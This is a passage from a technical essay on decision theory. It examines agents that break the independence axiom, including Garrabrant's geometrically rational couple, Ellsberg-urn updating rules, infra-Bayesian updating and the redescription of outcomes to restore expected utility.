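Both columns are preference functionals for this agent, since they rank the lotteries in the same order. But 1A exceeds 1B by more than 2B exceeds 2A in the first column, and by less in the second. The sizes of the gaps between values of $V$ therefore give no information about the agent, unlike the sizes of the gaps between expected utilities.

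$V$ isn't an expectation if the agent's preferences can reverse under mixing, so that it prefers $A$ to $B$ but prefers $pB+(1-p)C$ to $pA+(1-p)C$. A strict preference for randomising also shows that $V$ isn't an expectation, because it involves such a reversal. Suppose the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, but likes a fair coin toss between them more than $X$. Mixing each option equally with $X$ leaves $X$ unchanged and turns $Y$ into the coin toss, which the agent prefers to $X$.

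The agent in the table reverses its preferences but never strictly prefers to randomise. Its $w$ is convex, so a mixture of two lotteries is worth at most the average of their values. Betweenness preferences, which Dekel and Chew developed in the 1980s, also rule out a strict preference for randomising. They satisfy only the part of independence that makes an agent indifferent to mixing two lotteries it likes equally. An agent with betweenness preferences has straight indifference lines in the triangle of lotteries, but the lines needn't be parallel.

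### A couple who care about fairness

Garrabrant describes an agent that does want to randomise, and he thinks it would be right to. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he imagines an agent with several utility functions $U_i$, each taking values between 0 and 1. The agent finds the expected value of each one, then combines them by a geometric mean:

$$V(L)=\prod_i \big(\mathbb{E}_L[U_i]\big)^{q_i},$$

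where the weights $q_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Garrabrant calls a ranking of this form geometrically rational, though he offers the definition only for the purposes of that post. An agent with a single utility function is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With more than one, the product is zero whenever any of the expected values is zero, so the agent never completely sacrifices one set of preferences to another.

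His example treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as one agent. They are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would go to Boston if those were the only options. Then Bob hears of a job in California. He would much prefer California to either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of getting an offer, and they have to decide where to go if he doesn't get one.

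Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers below are illustrative. The couple weights both spouses equally, which amounts to ranking options by the product of the spouses' expected utilities.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| California | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.487 |
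| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.460 |
| 12.5% Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options. But with an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. Bob's expected utility is already so high that giving Alice her favourite city in the remaining cases increases the product more than choosing Boston would. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above 37.5%.

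The last row shows that if California isn't available, the couple prefer a biased coin toss with a 12.5% chance of Atlanta to going to either city for certain. This creates a difficulty for a couple who update, because they judge their options afresh after the toss. If the coin sends them to Boston, they compare 0.300 with 0.3025 and want to toss again, and they want to even more if it sends them to Atlanta. An updateless couple accept the result because they chose a policy that includes the toss.

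Now suppose the couple plan on Atlanta as their fallback, and Bob doesn't get the job. Someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they update, they compare 0.300 for Boston with 0.180 for Atlanta and pay, which is how a money pump starts. If they are updateless, they still compare the two policies, and switching would take them from 0.487 to slightly less than 0.460, so they don't want to switch and refuse. Garrabrant adds that if California had never been possible, they would gladly have paid a penny to go to Boston instead of Atlanta.

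He also considers a couple who accepted the job without thinking about a fallback, then lost it overnight when its funding disappeared. They have no earlier plan to keep to, but they can ask which fallback they would have chosen if they had thought about it, and go to Atlanta on that basis.

Bob could reasonably complain that he is living in Atlanta, with a utility of 0.2 instead of 0.6, because of a job he didn't get. If fairness means giving each spouse a decent life in the world they actually live in, the couple should go to Boston. Garrabrant's couple want fairness across all the worlds they thought possible, so they still count the California worlds as benefiting Bob after the offer has fallen through. The example shows that this preference is coherent, but it gives no reason to reject the view that fairness should be judged by what actually happens.

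The couple's choice is also entirely about distribution, since Atlanta and Boston both give them a total of 1.1. If Bob could compensate Alice one for one, they could live in either city, share the total equally, and have no reason to randomise. The example only works if the decision is too large for compensation to be practical.

Garrabrant thinks that individual people can sensibly treat their own different kinds of preferences in the same way. To write down a functional for such a person, we would need to know more about each $U_i$ than we need to know about an expected-utility function. Multiplying Bob's utilities by a constant changes nothing, since it multiplies every product by the same amount, but adding a constant can change the couple's choice. If we replace each of Bob's utilities $b$ with $(b+1)/2$, he still ranks all lotteries as before, but the product for Atlanta becomes 0.54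 and the product for Boston becomes 0.40, so the couple move to Atlanta. We therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each set of preferences, and we can't learn this by asking Bob alone calibration questions.

### An urn with unknown odds

An agent can also break independence because it has no single prior. An agent betting on the Ellsberg urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, might consider every split of black and yellow possible and rank each bet by its lowest probability of winning. It gives red 1/3 and black 0, because there might be no black balls. It gives "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls. So it prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single prior supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

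This agent sometimes wants to randomise too. Betting on black or on yellow scores 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, turn the urn into a two-stage problem. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on either red or black. A yellow ball automatically wins the prize in one version of the game and wins nothing in the other.

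- If yellow wins, planning to choose black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", so the agent plans to choose black.
- If yellow loses, planning to choose red amounts to betting on red, so the agent plans to choose red.

Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the rest of the two games is identical. An agent that looks only at what can still happen must make the same choice in both, so it has to abandon one of its plans. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent updates.

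The obvious way to update is to condition every possible prior on "not yellow". If there are no black balls, the drawn ball must be red, so black's lowest probability is 0. Red's lowest probability is 1/3, when there are 60 black balls. The agent therefore chooses red in both games. In the game where yellow wins, it had planned a policy that wins at least 2/3 of the time, but it ends up with one that might win only 1/3 of the time.

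People who dislike unknown odds do run into this conflict. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had people choose before and after receiving a signal about a three-colour urn. Most of those who were neutral about unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and separability, and behaved like Bayesian expected-utility maximisers. Most of those who disliked unknown odds violated at least one of the two conditions. The experiment can't show which one they ought to give up.

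One response is to change the set of priors so that the conflict never arises. Hanany and Klibanoff discuss a proposal by Epstein and Schneider in which the agent conditions every prior, but the set must be "rectangular". If the agent takes the chance of yellow from one prior and the chances of red and black, given that the ball isn't yellow, from another, the combination must also be in the set. For the urn, combining "there are no yellow balls" with "if the ball isn't yellow, it is red" gives a prior on which red is certain. Another combination gives red a probability of 1/9. The agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but its priors no longer reflect this. "Black or yellow" now has a lowest probability of 0, so the agent plans to choose red in both games. It carries out both plans, so it is consistent, but it no longer has the preferences we wanted to represent.

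### Keeping the value of the other branch

Another response is to let the agent learn, but have it remember what its policy would have achieved if it had observed something else. This is how updating works in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision developed for agents whose environment is too complex to match any of their hypotheses. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of hypotheses, instead of trusting a single one. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

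Suppose the agent has learned that $E$ happened. For each prior $q$ in its set, let $b_q$ be the expected utility that its policy gets from the worlds outside $E$. It then scores an action $a$ by

$$\min_q\Big[\sum_{s\in E}q(s)\,u(s,a)+b_q\Big].$$

The probabilities $q(s)$ are the original ones, because rescaling each prior separately so that its probabilities add up to 1 would bring back the problem. The full theory rescales and shifts the scores, but by the same amounts for every action, so the choice stays the same.

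In the urn example, winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. In the game where yellow wins, $b_q$ is the probability of yellow. The table gives the results for three possible urns, first when the agent conditions every prior and forgets the yellow branch, and then when it remembers that branch.

| Yellow balls | Red, branch forgotten | Black, branch forgotten | Red, branch remembered | Black, branch remembered |
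|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Lowest | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the game where yellow wins, an agent that counts the yellow branch gives black a score of 2/3 whatever the urn contains, so it sticks to its plan. If it ignored that branch, black would look terrible for an urn with 60 yellow balls, even though the agent was likely to win with that urn by drawing yellow. In the game where yellow loses, $b_q$ is 0 for every prior, and the agent chooses red as planned.

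The formula also shows why expected-utility agents can ignore the other branches. With only one prior, $b_q$ adds the same constant to every action's value, so it doesn't change which action is best. With several priors, $b_q$ varies between them, which can change which prior is the worst case for an action.

Diffractor and Vanessa's example uses a fair coin. The agent sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

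Suppose the agent would say "tails" after tails, and the coin has landed heads. If it considers only what can still happen, either answer has a worst case of 0, so it is indifferent. But the tails branch contributes 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent includes these amounts, saying "heads" gives 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. It should then say "tails", because the worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

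If the agent would have made the mistake of saying "heads" after tails, the tails branch contributes 0 in COPY and still contributes 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" after heads then has a worst case of 0.25, and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0. So the best answer after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails, even though neither environment lets one branch affect the other.

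The same method handles predictors when combined with the Nirvana trick. The agent treats each prediction Omega might make as a separate environment, and it gets infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction in its environment. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one where the prediction is wrong.

In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, suppose the coin has landed tails and utility is linear in dollars. The heads branch contributes 5,000 on average in the environment where Omega predicts payment, and nothing in the one where Omega predicts refusal. Paying gives $5{,}000-50=4{,}950$ in the first environment and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst case is 4,950. Refusing gives an infinite reward in the first and 0 in the second, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore pays, although it has updated on tails in this broader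 sense. Diffractor and Vanessa warn that the trick needs some repairs before it works in general. An infinite reward lets the theory represent any problem where the environment depends on the agent's policy, but it makes the mathematics uglier. A finite reward is tidier but covers fewer problems.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules use the other branch less directly. They are meant to leave the agent with an ordinary set of probabilities for what can still happen, so they don't store $b_q$. Instead, the agent's plan and its available options determine which priors it keeps. If the agent planned on $g$ and has learned $E$, the priors it keeps must make the planned action at least as good as any alternative that was available and that gives the same results as $g$ outside $E$.

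1. Find a prior $r$ in its set such that, given $E$, no available alternative has a higher expected utility than $g$.
2. Keep $r$, and condition it on $E$ by Bayes' rule.
3. Keep other priors only if, given $E$, they assign $g$ at least as high an expected utility as $r$ does. The resulting set must be convex.

After this, the worst case for $g$ is its value under $r$. Every alternative is worth no more than $g$ under $r$, so no alternative has a higher worst case, and $g$ can still be chosen.

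In the game where yellow wins, the agent planned on black. It can keep the priors with at least 30 black balls, so the probability of black is at least 1/2 and that of red is at most 1/2. In the game where yellow loses, it can keep the priors with at most 30 black balls, and it bets on red.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't always update in the same way on the same observation. A prior with exactly 30 black balls would work for both games, so their example adds a third option. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent can also take a ticket with a known 60% chance of winning. Its original plans are still best. But to prefer black to the ticket in the first game, it has to keep only priors with at least 45 black balls. In the second, it has to keep only those with at most 20, so no prior is in both sets.

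They prove more generally that no rule of this kind can always preserve the agent's plans if it doesn't depend on which options were available, even if it depends on the plan itself. For expected-utility agents, by contrast, Bayes' rule is the only rule that preserves plans without depending on the options.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to agents that don't go by the worst case. One such agent gives some weight to each possible urn and dislikes variation in its chances of winning from one urn to another. Suppose our urn is equally likely to contain 20 or 40 black balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives the 20-black urn a weight of 0.417 in either game. In one of the paper's worked cases, with the colours renamed to match, its rule shifts weight towards the urn that favours the planned bet. The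 20-black urn gets 0.459 if the agent planned to bet on red and yellow loses, and 0.376 if it planned to bet on black and yellow wins.

These revised weights help the agent carry out a plan. They aren't its best estimate of what is in the urn, since the colour of the ball carries the same evidence in both games. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this oddity by leaving the priors unchanged and putting the effect of the other branch into $b_q$. But its updated preferences can't in general be described by probabilities over the remaining worlds alone.

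The two approaches also differ in how much of the original ranking they preserve. An agent that remembers $b_q$ ranks all its remaining options as it would have ranked the corresponding policies at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the planned option stays best. They prove that none of their rules can always preserve the ranking of the options the agent didn't choose.

### What the agent has to give up

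An expected-utility agent can ignore any risk that its choice doesn't affect. Other agents often can't. Take the agent in the first table of this section, choosing between a certain million and a 90% chance of 5 million. Add a chance $r$ that some unrelated disaster will leave it with nothing, whichever it chooses. By the rank-dependent formula, it prefers the safe million only if

$$10\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}>12\cdot\frac{0.9(1-r)}{2-0.9(1-r)},$$

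which holds when $r$ is below 1/9. To make this simple choice, the agent needs to know whether all its unrelated chances of ruin add up to more or less than about 11%. If it is updateless, it also has to include disasters that its prior allowed for but that it has already escaped.

An agent can satisfy independence and still consider its total exposure to risk, because expected utility already accounts for risks that combine within a world. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility will be more careful with its savings if its house might burn down, because it would have to live on those savings after a fire. Independence only requires the agent to ignore worlds where its choice makes no difference. The agent above changes its mind because of worlds in which it gets nothing either way, and it is harder to see why those worlds should matter.

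Dropping independence can also make planning much harder. In the earlier five-step example, the agent had 31 possible histories to plan for and more than two billion policies. If no branch affects any other, an expected-utility agent can start from the last step and work backwards, making 31 small choices. With a different functional, the best action after one history can depend on the agent's actions after others, so the agent can't generally work backwards and may have to compare whole policies.

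The agent then has to remember enough about the decision tree to act on its plan, and how much that is depends on the functional. An infra-Bayesian agent needs one number for each prior, though to calculate these numbers it has to know what its policy would do in the other branches. For worst-case agents, Hanany and Klibanoff show that the only options that matter are those that agree with the plan outside $E$ and that no other such option beats within $E$. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) turns the approach into algorithms that it describes as concise and easy to implement. So the agent doesn't have to remember the whole tree, but it needs more than its current probabilities and options.

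An agent that breaks independence and updates without this extra memory may pay to avoid free information. In the game where yellow wins, the agent that conditions every prior would do better by its original standard if nobody told it whether the ball was yellow. If it has to bet before being told, it chooses "black or yellow" and wins at least 2/3 of the time. If it is told first, it will bet on red and might win only 1/3 of the time. So before the draw, it would rather have a ticket with a 40% chance of the same prize than play the game and be told.

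Free information doesn't make an updateless agent worse off, whatever its preference functional, because the agent can ignore what it learns and follow any policy it could have followed before. The exception is when someone else acts differently because the agent has the information, since those policies may then lead to different outcomes.

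## Restoring independence by describing outcomes more finely

An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility can seem to violate independence if we describe its outcomes too coarsely. When we leave out something the agent cares about, we treat two different outcomes as the same. Once we add the missing consideration to the outcomes, we can represent the agent's preferences with an expected-utility function. But without some limit on what we may add, we could do this for any preferences.

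### A parent with one treat

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the best-known example. A parent has a single indivisible treat that both their daughter and their son want. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either one. No utility function on "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it" fits this preference, as with any strict preference for randomising.

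The economist Peter Diamond raised the same problem in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, illustrate it with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. They point out that Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which can accommodate Allais's preferences, doesn't help, because in her theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

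The obvious repair is to say that the parent cares about fairness. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because the parent picked her". Suppose an outcome has utility 1 if either child gets the treat after a fair toss, and utility 0 if either child gets it without one. Then the toss has expected utility 1, and giving the treat outright has expected utility 0.

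This also explains why the parent doesn't toss again. Suppose the daughter wins, and the son argues that a parent who prefers a toss to giving her the treat ought to toss once more. On the coarse description, a parent who updates has to agree after every toss. On the finer description, giving the daughter the treat after a fair toss is already worth 1, so another toss gains nothing, and the parent can update and still keep to the plan.

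Fallenstein gave the same answer to a version of the example in which the gift is a car. A LessWrong author called Academian kept the original outcomes and interpreted indifference more weakly. On this reading, the parent may like the toss better, but not enough to give up any chance of something that matters. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this works only for slight preferences. Academian's reading can't account for a parent who would accept a small extra risk of neither child getting the treat in return for a fair toss.

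### Missing a near-certain prize

Thornley's reply to the Allais preferences was a repair of this kind, since he counted getting nothing with extra disappointment as a separate outcome. Suppose an agent gives utility 0 to getting nothing, 10 to 1 million dollars, 12 to 5 million, and −10 to getting nothing after turning down a certain million. Then 1A is worth 10 and 1B is worth

$$0.9\times12-0.1\times10=9.8,$$

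so the agent takes the certain million. The second choice doesn't include a certain million to turn down, so 2A is worth 5 and 2B is worth 5.4. One utility function now fits both preferences.

The same function also predicts choices in the switch game. An agent that leaves the switch at B after tails gives up a certain million, which it could have taken by moving the switch to A, so it will be disappointed if it loses. Leaving the switch at B is therefore worth $0.45\times12-0.05\times10=4.9$, which is less than the 5 it gets from A. So disappointment can't explain why the updateless agent described earlier leaves the switch at B. A disappointment-averse agent would pay a penny to lock the switch there before the toss, because it would then have no certain million to refuse and so wouldn't be disappointed if it lost.

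We can also test the explanation by removing the disappointment. A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* suggested giving the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser what happened. Anyone who still chose as people do in Allais's gambles would be violating independence for some other reason. Nobody in the discussion knew of a study that had tried this. One reader said they would still choose the same way, since it would be so bad for the charity to get nothing. That alone doesn't explain the pattern, because if getting nothing is bad enough to make the certain million better in the first choice, expected utility also favours the safer option in the second.

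*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers an agent that cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences. Adding disappointment to the descriptions of its outcomes would misrepresent what it cares about. According to the paper, it is far from obvious that such an agent is irrational. The paper also cites Weber (1998) for an extended argument that these preferences still violate independence when the outcome descriptions include regret or disappointment.

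### Outcomes that record other worlds

A utility function on final balance already represents the updateless agent that pays Omega, so that agent doesn't need finer outcome descriptions. They matter for agents like Garrabrant's couple, who prefer Atlanta to Boston as a fallback when they had a good chance of going to California. For them, "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California" and "Atlanta, with California never possible" must count as different outcomes.

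The plan with Atlanta as the fallback had a value of 0.487. If California keeps its value of 0.5, Atlanta after an 80% chance of California must be worth about 0.436, compared with 0.18 for Atlanta on its own. But we could also leave Atlanta at 0.18 and raise California to 0.564. We can't tell from the couple's ranking of policies which outcome the fairness improves.

Bradley and Stefánsson develop a general way of putting other worlds into outcomes. They represent each possibility as a list, which gives the actual world first and then the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions. A probability $p$ and a utility $u$ apply to whole lists. The desirability of a proposition $\alpha$ is the average utility of the lists that make it true:

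$$Des(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{\omega\in\alpha}u(\omega)\,p(\omega)}{Prob(\alpha)}.$$

Write (Bob; Ann) for "Bob gets the kidney, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way". The toss is then worth

$$\tfrac12Des(\text{Bob; Ann})+\tfrac12Des(\text{Ann; Bob}),$$

while giving the kidney to Bob outright is worth $Des(\text{Bob; Bob})$. Someone who thinks it matters that the other patient had a chance can assign a higher value to the toss than to either outright gift.

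Bradley and Stefánsson think labeling an outcome "fair" isn't enough, because we also need to know what about the lottery makes it fair. Their lists give at least part of the answer, and they handle regret the same way. Winning nothing is worse when the agent would certainly have won something by choosing differently.

The conditionals have to be counterfactual for this to work. Someone who knows that the coin landed heads has no use for "if the coin lands tails, Ann gets the kidney", but they may still care whether Ann would have got the kidney if it had landed tails.

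Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that such preferences can maximise desirability without maximising expected utility, which they define as a sum of separate contributions from what would happen in each state. Their definition is narrower than the one used here, under which desirability is still an expectation, with the lists as its outcomes.

Bradley and Stefánsson also distinguish two ideas that are easily confused. Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. Additivity across worlds means that a policy's value is a sum of separate terms, one for each world. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by arguing that heads and tails can't both happen, so what we would get after one shouldn't affect our choice about the other. His argument appeals to ethical actualism, but Bradley and Stefánsson show that ethical actualism doesn't by itself imply additivity,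 and an agent can reject ethical actualism while accepting additivity. For example, the agent that pays Omega after tails cares about the money it would have received after heads, but how much it values that money doesn't depend on what it has after tails.

For some preferences, outcomes have to record both what would have happened and how likely it was. For example, if the chance of California had been below 37.5%, the couple would have preferred Boston as their fallback, even though they would still have gone to California if Bob had got the job. The simplest way to make sure nothing is missing is to attach the whole policy to every outcome.

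### Labelling every outcome with its policy

Write $(o,f)$ for outcome $o$ reached under policy $f$. Take any numerical ranking $V$ of the policies, and let $u(o,f)=V(f)$ for every $o$. The expected utility of $f$ is then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(o(s,f),f)=\sum_s P(s)\,V(f)=V(f).$$

If we describe outcomes finely enough, every ranking of policies that we can express in numbers has an expected-utility function, even one that puts a coin toss above both of its results. An agent that prefers losing 100 dollars in every world to gaining 100 in every world has a utility function too, so dominance, like independence, no longer rules out any of these rankings. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* similarly argues that we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty for agents that value uncertain prospects for their own sake.

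A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* argued that an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses a policy, because it has a numerical utility function "just not over the same stuff" as an ordinary agent. If this means that the agent assigns numbers to policies, it is true of every agent that can rank them. The claim is much stronger if it means that the agent has a utility function over outcomes that different policies can share.

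The labels also make it impossible to tell from an agent's choices whether it updates. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, suppose every outcome of paying has utility 4,950 and every outcome of refusing has utility 0. After tails, an agent that updates compares "lost 100 dollars, having the policy of paying" with "lost nothing, having the policy of refusing", and pays because the first has higher utility. Since all the outcomes of a policy have the same utility, learning which world is actual can't change the agent's choice.

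Even these utilities are arbitrary. If a policy leads to two equally likely outcomes, we can raise the utility of one and lower the utility of the other by the same amount without affecting any choice between policies. To fix the numbers, we would have to ask how much someone would value getting each outcome with certainty. For the couple, one such outcome is "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California", which they can't get with certainty because they would then have had no chance of California.

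A couple who update can make some sense of the question, because once the job has fallen through and they have chosen Atlanta, they are certain to get this outcome. An updateless couple judge everything from their prior, which gives the outcome a probability of at most 20%, so for them a lottery that gives it with certainty is impossible. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still requires them to rank that lottery along with all the others.

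The philosopher John Broome noticed a similar problem when he included fairness and regret in the outcomes of Savage's theory. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the repair conflicts with what Broome calls the rectangular field assumption, which requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. They avoid this conflict by using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't require preferences about impossible propositions.

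If we instead apply independence only to lotteries that some policy produces, policy labels leave it with nothing to apply to. A mixture of the lotteries from $f$ and $g$ contains outcomes labelled $f$ and $g$, and no policy produces such a mixture. Tossing a coin between $f$ and $g$ is a third policy, and all its outcomes have its own label. If we extend the axiom to impossible lotteries, it restricts the agent's answers to hypothetical questions but not its ranking of policies.

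### Which differences should count?

Broome saw that unlimited redescription would, in the same way, stop transitivity from constraining preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his example. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, which looks like a cycle. Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If these count as different outcomes, he can rank them, from best to worst, as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

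Broome's rule is that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A second version allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent when it has no rational basis for a preference. The parent may distinguish a fair toss from an outright gift if fairness is something a rational person can care about. But an agent couldn't prefer one outcome to another merely because they are labeled with different policies.

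The rule requires us to judge some preferences before we can apply the axioms, which will bother anyone who thinks that any consistent preferences are rational. It also doesn't settle the dispute about the couple. Someone who agrees with Samuelson will say that it isn't rational to value Atlanta more because of a job that never came through, and the couple will say that it is. They disagree about whether other worlds can matter, which we have to decide before we can use the rule.

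James Dreier proposed asking the agent instead. Maurice could consider an impossible choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". If he would choose to stay at home, he cares about the distinction. Mamou objects that someone else could have the same cycle for a different reason. Mauricette loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Dreier's question about mountaineering wouldn't reveal her reason. Mamou accepts that such answers can be evidence of what an agent cares about, but thinks we need a separate theory of how agents represent their options, because decision theory takes the description of those options as given.

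*On The Independence Axiom* argues that describing outcomes more finely makes independence unfalsifiable. Under what it calls the abstract version of the axiom, an outcome can include feelings, the history of the decision and how a lottery was run, so any behaviour is compatible with the axiom. The applied version, which the essay argues against, uses tangible outcomes such as money or years of life, and people's choices in Allais's gambles violate it.

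A defender can reply that if the parent values fairness, an outcome that includes only who got the treat is incomplete, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a utility function over incomplete outcomes. This is a good reply when we have some reason, apart from the choice being explained, to think the agent cares about the added detail, but it doesn't justify adding whatever would make the preferences fit. One reader of the essay asked whether any pattern of choices would clearly count as a violation, and the answer depends on what we include in the outcomes.

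### Testing a redescription

First decide what the outcomes will record. Then look for a set of choices in which the agent strictly prefers $f_i$ to $g_i$, and a way of choosing one of them at random, with probability $\lambda_i$ for each, such that

$$\sum_i\lambda_i L(f_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i L(g_i),$$

where $L(f)$ is the lottery that $f$ produces. The options the agent prefers would then give exactly the same chance of every outcome as the ones it rejects. No expected-utility function allows this, since the left side would have to be worth more than the right. With finitely many choices and outcomes, some function fits all the preferences whenever there is no such match.

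Suppose a die roll decides which of the two choices from the switch game an agent with Allais's preferences faces, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. If outcomes record only money, the options the agent picks give it a 1/3 chance of 1 million, a 30% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. The options it rejects give the same chances. If outcomes also record disappointment, the picked and rejected options are no longer equivalent, because only the rejected options can leave the agent with nothing after it turned down a certain million.

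| What the outcomes record | A pattern they still forbid |
|---|---|
| Money | Preferring 1A to 1B, and 2B to 2A |
| Money, and whether the agent turned down a certain million | Preferring 1A to 1B, but leaving the switch at B when it could still be moved |
| Who gets the treat, and whether a fair toss decided it | Preferring a toss if the treat is sure to arrive, but an outright gift if there is a 50% chance that it won't |
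| Who gets the kidney, and who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Preferring a fair coin both to one biased towards Ann and to one equally biased towards Bob |
| The whole policy | Only cycles, such as preferring $f$ to $g$, $g$ to $h$ and $h$ to $f$ |
| The option taken, and every alternative to it | None |

If each outcome is labeled with the policy that produced it, no two policies share an outcome. The preferred and rejected sides can then match only if each policy has the same total weight on both, which requires a cycle of preferences. Transitivity already forbids such cycles, so independence adds no further constraint.

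Recording the city and the chance of California is not enough for Garrabrant's couple, because independence would still rule out their preference for a biased toss between Atlanta and Boston when California is impossible. We could instead record each spouse's expected utility. This would still restrict the couple's preferences, since they could not prefer one policy to another if both gave each spouse the same expected utility. But each policy would then lead with certainty to a single outcome, its pair of expected utilities, so independence would not constrain the couple's choice between policies.

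## Separating probability from utility when nothing is updated

The formula for $V(f)$ combines a prior with a utility function, and so far we have treated these as two separate facts about the agent. They seem easy to tell apart when an agent updates, because evidence changes its probabilities but not its utilities, whereas in an updateless agent neither changes. We can infer from its ranking of policies at most how much each outcome counts in each world, and we can divide that weight between probability and utility in many ways.

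### One function for all the worlds

The most general agent in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* has no prior over worlds. It has a utility function $U$ on vectors $(E_1,E_2,\dots)$, where $E_i$ is the history of the $i$th world-program it cares about. If the agent can work out what every program would do, each policy produces one vector, and the agent picks the policy whose vector has the highest $U$.

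A prior appears only in a special case. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, Dai writes, we can represent its preferences by a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each:

$$U(E_1,E_2,\dots)=\sum_i P_i\,u_i(E_i).$$

Additivity across worlds can be hard to recognise. Suppose two worlds pay the agent $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars, both positive, and $U=x_1x_2$. This agent ranks payoff vectors exactly as an agent with equal weights and logarithmic utility would, because the logarithm is increasing and $\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$. The worlds still seem to interact, because an extra dollar in one raises $U$ by more when the agent has more in the other.

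The two agents differ only when they are unsure about mathematics, because Dai's algorithm then averages $U$ itself. For example, suppose each can choose between $(2,4)$ for certain and a bet on a theorem they think is 50% likely to be true. The bet gives $(4,4)$ if the theorem is true and $(1,1)$ if it is false. The first agent values the certain option at 8 and the bet at 8.5, so it takes the bet. The second values them at $\log 8$ and $\tfrac12\log16=\log4$, so it turns the bet down.

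### When the ranking is a sum

Savage's sure-thing principle is the condition that makes a ranking additive. If two policies lead to the same history in some worlds, the agent's preference between them must not change when we replace that shared history with any other. This is close to the independence axiom, but it is stated without probabilities.

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, set out a theorem that Debreu proved in 1960 and that the economist Gorman developed further. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of money, that at least three worlds matter to the agent, and that it prefers more money in each of them. Suppose also that its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Then it satisfies the sure-thing principle if and only if it ranks policies by

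$$\sum_j V_j(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is what the policy pays in world $j$. The ranking determines the functions $V_j$ up to one positive scale that they all share and a separate constant for each world. As with the calibration questions, the agent has to rank every way of assigning money to worlds, including many that no policy could bring about.

With only two worlds, as in counterfactual mugging, the sure-thing principle demands very little, since the agent already prefers more money in one world whatever it has in the other. Consider an agent that adds up its two payoffs and counts the lower one twice. It is indifferent between $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$, which both score 6, and between $(4,3)$ and $(6,2)$, which both score 10. If its ranking were a sum, we could add these two equations and cancel the common terms to get

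$$V_1(2)+V_2(3)=V_1(6)+V_2(1).$$

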